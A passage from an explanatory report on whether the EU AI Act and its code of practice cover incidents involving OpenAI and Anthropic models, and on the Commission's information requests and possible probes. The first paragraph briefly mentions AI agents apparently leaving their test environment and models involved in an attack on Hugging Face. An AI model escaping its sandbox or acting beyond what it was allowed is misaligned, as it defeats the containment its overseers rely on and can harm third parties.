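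The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Lawyers have disputed the Act's reach on this ground, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The exemption does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", but a lab could reply that it never meant its agents to leave the test environment. At least one of OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face attack also seems to have been on sale already, which weakens the company's claim to the exemption. The code is broader than the Act, since signatories promise to manage risks throughout a model's development. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore have broken their commitments under the code without violating the Act.

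The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission has "only sent requests for information" and is assessing the replies. No fine or order against either company has been announced.

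Virkkunen said the October requests covered issues "such as security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Her list, which was not exhaustive, did not mention testing time, staffing or computing power. If the AI Office has not asked about these, it could conclude that a lab's safeguards failed without learning whether the lab had tried to save money or time.
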